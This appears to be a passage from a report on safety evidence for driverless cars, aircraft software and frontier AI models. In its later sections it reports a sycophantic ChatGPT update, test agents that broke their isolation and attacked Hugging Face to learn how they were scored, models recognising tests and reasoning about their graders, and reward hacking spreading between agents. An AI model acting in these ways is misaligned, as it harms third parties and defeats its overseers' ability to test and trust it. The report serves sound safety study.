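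About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This can't explain most of the reduction in injuries, because crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82% rarer, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard. The crash rates for human drivers include drunk and distracted drivers, so the record shows that the cars are safer than the average driver, but not whether they are safer than a careful one. Neither study covers freeways or places with much snow.

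The total of 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only if the system never changes and no one dies over that distance. At the human death rate, a fleet would have about three deaths over that distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to report on deaths separately.

The record also covers only one company. Others don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and two of them ended their programmes after serious crashes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A base rate for new driverless companies should include these programmes, just as a base rate for new rockets should include companies that gave up after early failures.

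### School buses, floods and closed lanes

Waymo issued at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. Such a recall is usually a software update, which Waymo installs itself because it owns the cars.

| Recall | What the cars did | Cars covered | The fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Installed in November 2025, but more cases followed |
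| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Interim update in April |
| June 2026 | Drove into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Installed in June, but more cases followed |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No permanent fix when Waymo filed the recall |
| November 2026 | Moved off against a police officer's signal | 4,488 | Installed by 6 November |

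The school bus failures began with an August 2025 update that changed how Waymo's software predicted what other road users would do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, explains that the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no such trouble before the update, but afterwards some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing.

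The first known case of a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus was on 22 September 2025. Engineers found the cause in October, after the number of cases rose, and updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. But *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, including a new one that week. Waymo did not test its software with the district's own buses until December. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations came after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

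Waymo's cars also had trouble with construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped its freeway trips, installed new software and began resuming them on 25 June.

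From 1 October to 6 November, eight more cars entered closed lanes, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo tightened its limits on where the cars could drive, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. Two days later California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The state also cited a car that had tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city. None of the closed-lane cases had caused a collision or an injury.

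Waymo had foreseen these situations, at least in general terms. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, said at the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. The surprise was that the cars still mishandled them, even after a fix.

### A good average and an unfamiliar situation

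An average crash rate weights each situation by how often the cars meet it, so a rare situation can be dangerous while barely changing the average. Suppose a car meets a closed freeway lane once every 100,000 miles, drives into it one time in ten, and injures someone in one out of a hundred of those cases. This would add one injury crash per 100 million miles, raising Waymo's rate from 0.67 per million miles to 0.68. A worker behind the cones would still face a one in ten chance that an approaching car drives in. California's ban is compatible with the record of 82% fewer injury crashes, because a regulator can reasonably care about the danger to that worker as well as the average rate.

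Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week and so regularly meet situations that one person might see once in a lifetime. It argues that its crash rates would not be so low if the cars could not handle these situations. The low rates are good evidence that the cars can handle situations common enough to affect the rates, but weak evidence that they can handle rarer ones.

The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a rule that gives a rough estimate of how often new kinds of trouble will appear. The chance of meeting a new kind in the next mile is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the miles driven. If a fleet had met 27 kinds exactly once in 270 million miles, a new kind would appear about every 10 million miles, or every two weeks at 5 million miles a week. The rule assumes that driving conditions stay the same, so a move to a new city or to freeways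 would probably bring surprises faster.

Cars also fail in groups, because they all run much the same software. Seven cars entered the Bay Area construction lanes on one day. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that a power cut in San Francisco caused Waymo cars to shut down. When one human driver makes a mistake at a closure, the next driver usually doesn't repeat it.

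### What an update does to earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation is valid only if the system and its use stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini notes in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo changes both, and it combines all software releases in its safety figures because separate figures would rest on too few miles. If each release counted as a new program, as Littlewood recommends for safety-critical software, a fleet driving 5 million miles a week would have to keep one release unchanged for 55 weeks to reach the calculation's 275 million miles.

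Most updates change only part of the software, so discarding all the earlier miles would waste evidence. New miles can replace the old ones sooner for common outcomes than for rare ones. If an update made injury crashes ten times as common, Waymo's cars would have about seven in the next million miles instead of fewer than one, and the company would notice within days. If an update raised the death rate to ten times the human rate, the fleet would have to drive 27.5 million miles before the chance of at least one death reached 95%. The road record can provide reassurance about common harms soon after an update, but for a while the case that the update hasn't made rare, severe harms more common depends on work done before release.

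Waymo answers that it judges every release against set criteria before any car uses it, and treats results on the road as a check on that process. Daniels and Tudor similarly defended DO-178 by pointing to the record of aircraft that had followed it. This argument gets stronger as more releases perform well. The August 2025 update is evidence against it, because a change to one part of the software made a previously harmless feature fail, and the checks before release did not stop it.

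### Why aircraft rules do not fit learned components

A company can put a driverless car on the road and recall it later, but an aircraft maker has to satisfy regulators before carrying passengers. The aircraft maker would also need a far longer operating record. If Waymo's cars averaged 20 miles an hour, they took about 13.6 million hours to drive 271.3 million miles. Even with no failures, that record would show only that the failure rate was below one in 4.5 million hours, which is about 220 times the limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft.

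DO-178 fills this gap with rules for developers, but the rule that they trace each requirement to code assumes that people wrote the code. Consider a learned component that finds the runway in a camera picture. It consists of many small calculations of the form:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

The x values come from the picture or from earlier calculations. Training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the number b. Engineers can trace the short program that does these calculations to a requirement to multiply and add correctly. But whether the component finds the runway depends on thousands or millions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "find the runway at dusk", so engineers have no line of code to link to that requirement or to inspect when the component misses a runway.

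Coverage rules also lose their value, because a component that recognised no runways at all could have excellent coverage. Processing one photograph can execute almost every statement in the program, so a single test could come close to full statement coverage. The stricter rule for Level A adds little, because it concerns decisions in the code and this code has few of them.

The training data partly replaces detailed requirements. If it contains no snow-covered runways, the component has not been trained to handle them. Assessors would have to check whether the data matches the conditions of use, which DO-178 does not require.

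Engineers are writing a separate standard for this purpose. SAE International, a US-based standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019. Its first document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why companies could not rely on existing standards for AI. The new standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. Like DO-178, it is a standard for the development process. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date.

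Regulators are addressing AI in stages. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that stop learning before release from those that keep learning in service. The first kind can at least stay the same between approval and use. In November 2025, EASA proposed rules on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. Supporting documents for the joint standard will take longer. EUROCAE has set a target of June 2027 for a study of what the standard still lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

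## What AI developers' tests have missed, and estimates of rare behaviour, 2025 to 2026

A driverless-car company can add a few cars and streets at a time, but an update to a chatbot can reach all its users in two days. Chatbots run on large language models, which are learned systems trained mostly on text. Developers test each new model before release, and they test the most capable ones (frontier models) the most. Few developers have published detailed accounts of what those tests missed. These accounts can't be used to calculate a base rate, but they help explain why particular checks failed.

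### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear enough that OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

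OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release:

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Nothing about sycophancy, which they did not measure |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |
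| Conversations with expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI had good metrics for the update, but a few testers had subjective doubts. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, the score a model is trained to raise. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user trial also relied partly on ratings, so a model that had learned to please its raters would do well in both training and the trial. In the barrier model, the trial had a D of about zero for this fault.

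OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release checked for it. Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signals were likewise known about but not tested for. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and that doubts about a model's behaviour can block a release even when the measurements look good.

### The agent incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of cybersecurity skills. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the evaluation group METR carried out at OpenAI's invitation.

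The test relied on the false assumptions that the agents could not communicate and that every task had a solution. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had those tasks. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined anyway.

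The 700 agents shared information and divided up the work, so their failures were not independent. Together they reached goals that none could have reached alone. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this, however often OpenAI repeated the test.

Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI was using internally, so in one sense a test exposed a dangerous behaviour early. But the harm reached another company during the test. Testing is a safe first run only if the barrier around the test works, and this barrier was also operating under new conditions.

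Earlier signs included agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May, as one of the investigators notes in a summary under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so their report can't show which one should have stopped the attack.

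### Rehearsing a release

When a developer finds a surprise before release and fixes it, the public seldom hears about it. Well-known incidents are therefore a biased sample of how tests perform. A better sample comes from a method that OpenAI researchers checked against four of the company's own releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

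1. Take a random sample of users' conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use other AI models to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and to count the known kinds.
4. After the release, count again in real conversations and compare.

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a web search, which the team calls "calculator hacking". When the team rehearsed that release afterwards, the search in step 3 found this behaviour, so they would have known about it before any user saw it. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations, and none did. Both results are encouraging, but the first concerns a fairly common behaviour and the second a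 release with no new surprise to find.

Forecasts of how often known misbehaviour would occur were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the rehearsal predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But its forecasts were closer than the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it in only 11 of 20 categories.

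The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was again for calculator hacking. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the rehearsal and the real ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Starliner's engineers had a similar problem when they tested it with an inaccurate emulator.

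Agents are harder to test before release because they change files and send requests, and an unreleased model acting on live systems could do the harm the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had another AI model imitate those systems. They then showed a third model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the imitating model had little information, the third model chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original code and past responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

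### Forecasting behaviour that tests never show

Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations. A test of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including one such failure, but a service that handles billions of queries a day would have hundreds every day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to forecast these failures from near misses.

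A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. The probability that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour is called its elicitation probability, p. It can be measured even if the behaviour never appears in the test, because a model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The forecast then works as follows:

1. Generate many queries of one kind, such as requests for instructions to make a dangerous substance, and take between 100 and 1,000 of them as the test sample.
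2. Calculate p for each query, for example as the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all queries that would score higher, and fit a straight line: ln S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. The score at that point gives p for the most dangerous query among n.
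6. Compare the forecast with the highest p in a much larger set of queries.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p for the worst query by the same factor, which is 1.5 in the invented example below.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
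| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who saw only the first two rows might consider the model safe. The total risk is higher still because every query adds to it, and over enough queries it can approach 100% even when every p is small.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. In tests on dangerous substances, they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 and came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Still, the forecast was too low, and so falsely reassuring, in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

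They also forecast how often a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose a harmful option, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. These forecasts were off by a factor of 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for forecasts using the bell curve.

The sets in these comparisons were at most 1,000 times the size of the test sample. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would mean extrapolating a millionfold from a line through ten points. Butler and Finelli had a similar worry about extending a curve fitted to six repairs.

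Two methods from 2026 avoid the line by making failures common enough to count. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create a deliberately unsafe version of a model, count its harmful answers, and correct for how much more likely it is than the original to give them. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, and can measure a probability of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

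Their results also show that checking one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude.

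The other method needs no access to a model's inner workings. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a series of less rare ones. In each round, they keep the prompts that produced the worst behaviour and generate similar ones. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models produce excessively long answers. But their prompts are strings of words drawn from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

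### Inputs that the test lacked

All these methods depend on the test inputs resembling the inputs models receive in use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) checked the straight-line forecast on real messages marked as toxic in a public collection of conversations. They measured how likely each model's reply was to begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

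They explain that a rare kind of input can follow a different trend from common ones. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts would have a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while 10 billion prompts in use would include about 100. If the model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, even clever analysis of the common prompts will not help predict the rare behaviour.

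Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model, by training it so that a forecast from a small sample matches the worst results in a large one. In two artificial settings, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. The idea is promising, but the training has to include the rare kinds of input, or something like them, and new users, tools and abilities can create kinds that nobody included.

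### Models that recognise tests

Models can also often tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It often recognised tests by their format, such as an exam-style question.

A model that recognises a test when asked may not behave differently in it. But in tests designed to look for deception and cheating, GPT-5.2's own reasoning mentioned how people were overseeing or grading it in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. Rehearsals based on real conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real use on every measure of this kind. They therefore greatly reduce the problem for ordinary conversations, but can't do so for a first critical try, because past conversations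 contain no example of one.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The forecasts also assume that failures are independent, which may not hold for agents that read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it.

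In the main model Vaid tested, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When agents could see a shared record in which a teammate's cheat was marked as accepted, 94% cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% did. A developer who tested agents one at a time would expect about one agent in a team of 16 to cheat, but the expected number would be 15 once every member had seen an accepted cheat.

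Catching cheats did not always prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected work stayed in a record that other agents could see and learn from. Of the agents that saw a cheat there, nearly always marked as rejected, 34% still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

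Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and on a second problem in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks with one faulty test, so the percentages may not carry over to other work. But the general problem is hard to dismiss, because in the July incident the agents began cooperating without anyone planting an example.

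### Safety cases for frontier AI

Since no single test is enough, some developers have turned to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and the aerospace industry also uses it.

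The argument starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. For example, the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk might depend on the claims that it would not make attackers better at known methods and that it can't devise new kinds of attack. Test results would then support both.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in such an argument. They took a fragment with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To have 95% confidence in the fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each part, they would have only 48% confidence in the fragment. A full safety case has many more parts, and some concern future events, such as what attackers will try.

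Barrett and colleagues found that trying to estimate the probabilities improved the argument, and they suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might raise confidence. That would work only to the extent that the arguments don't share a mistake. They also tried having language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but a panel of similar models may agree on a wrong answer.

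Frontier AI has no equivalent of DO-178C, they note, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, make the more basic complaint that AI developers tend to write a safety case just before release, to explain why tests found nothing alarming. Aircraft engineers start theirs with the first design decisions and update it until the aircraft retires. They write that an aeroplane is safe because of how people designed it, not because it didn't crash in tests. The criticism is fair, but it is harder to act on for a learned system, because developers choose the data and the rewards and have much less control over what the model learns from them.

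### Developers' thresholds and aviation's limit

Aviation rules limit how likely a failure may be, whereas frontier AI developers mostly specify what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger protection.

| | What sets the level of protection | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The worst effect of a failure | Less than one in a billion per flight hour, if the effect is catastrophic |
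| OpenAI | Tiers of ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon | Severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Anthropic | Thresholds of ability or use, such as AI that could sabotage work people rely on it for | One threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a number for the size of a disaster, but its rules for accepting a risk set no maximum probability. The company considers both scale and probability and reaches a "holistic judgment". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, and warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that one developer has set numerical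 thresholds for biological and chemical risks.

These thresholds serve a similar purpose to the software levels in DO-178. But an aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator, while a frontier AI developer largely decides for itself whether its argument is strong enough.

Some researchers want developers to state limits on risk, as aviation does. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) prefers limits such as a maximum chance per year of a given amount of damage. GovAI's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* calls such limits more principled than thresholds based on a model's abilities, but harder to use. The evidence on rare behaviour supports both points. A million realistic conversations without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 330,000 conversations.

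Developers also could not simply adopt aviation's one-in-a-billion figure, because the number of failures it allows depends on how much people use the system. The world's airliners fly roughly a billion hours in 15 years, so a fault that destroyed an aircraft once in a billion hours would do so about once in that time. A chatbot that answered two billion queries a day and failed catastrophically once in a billion queries would do so twice a day.
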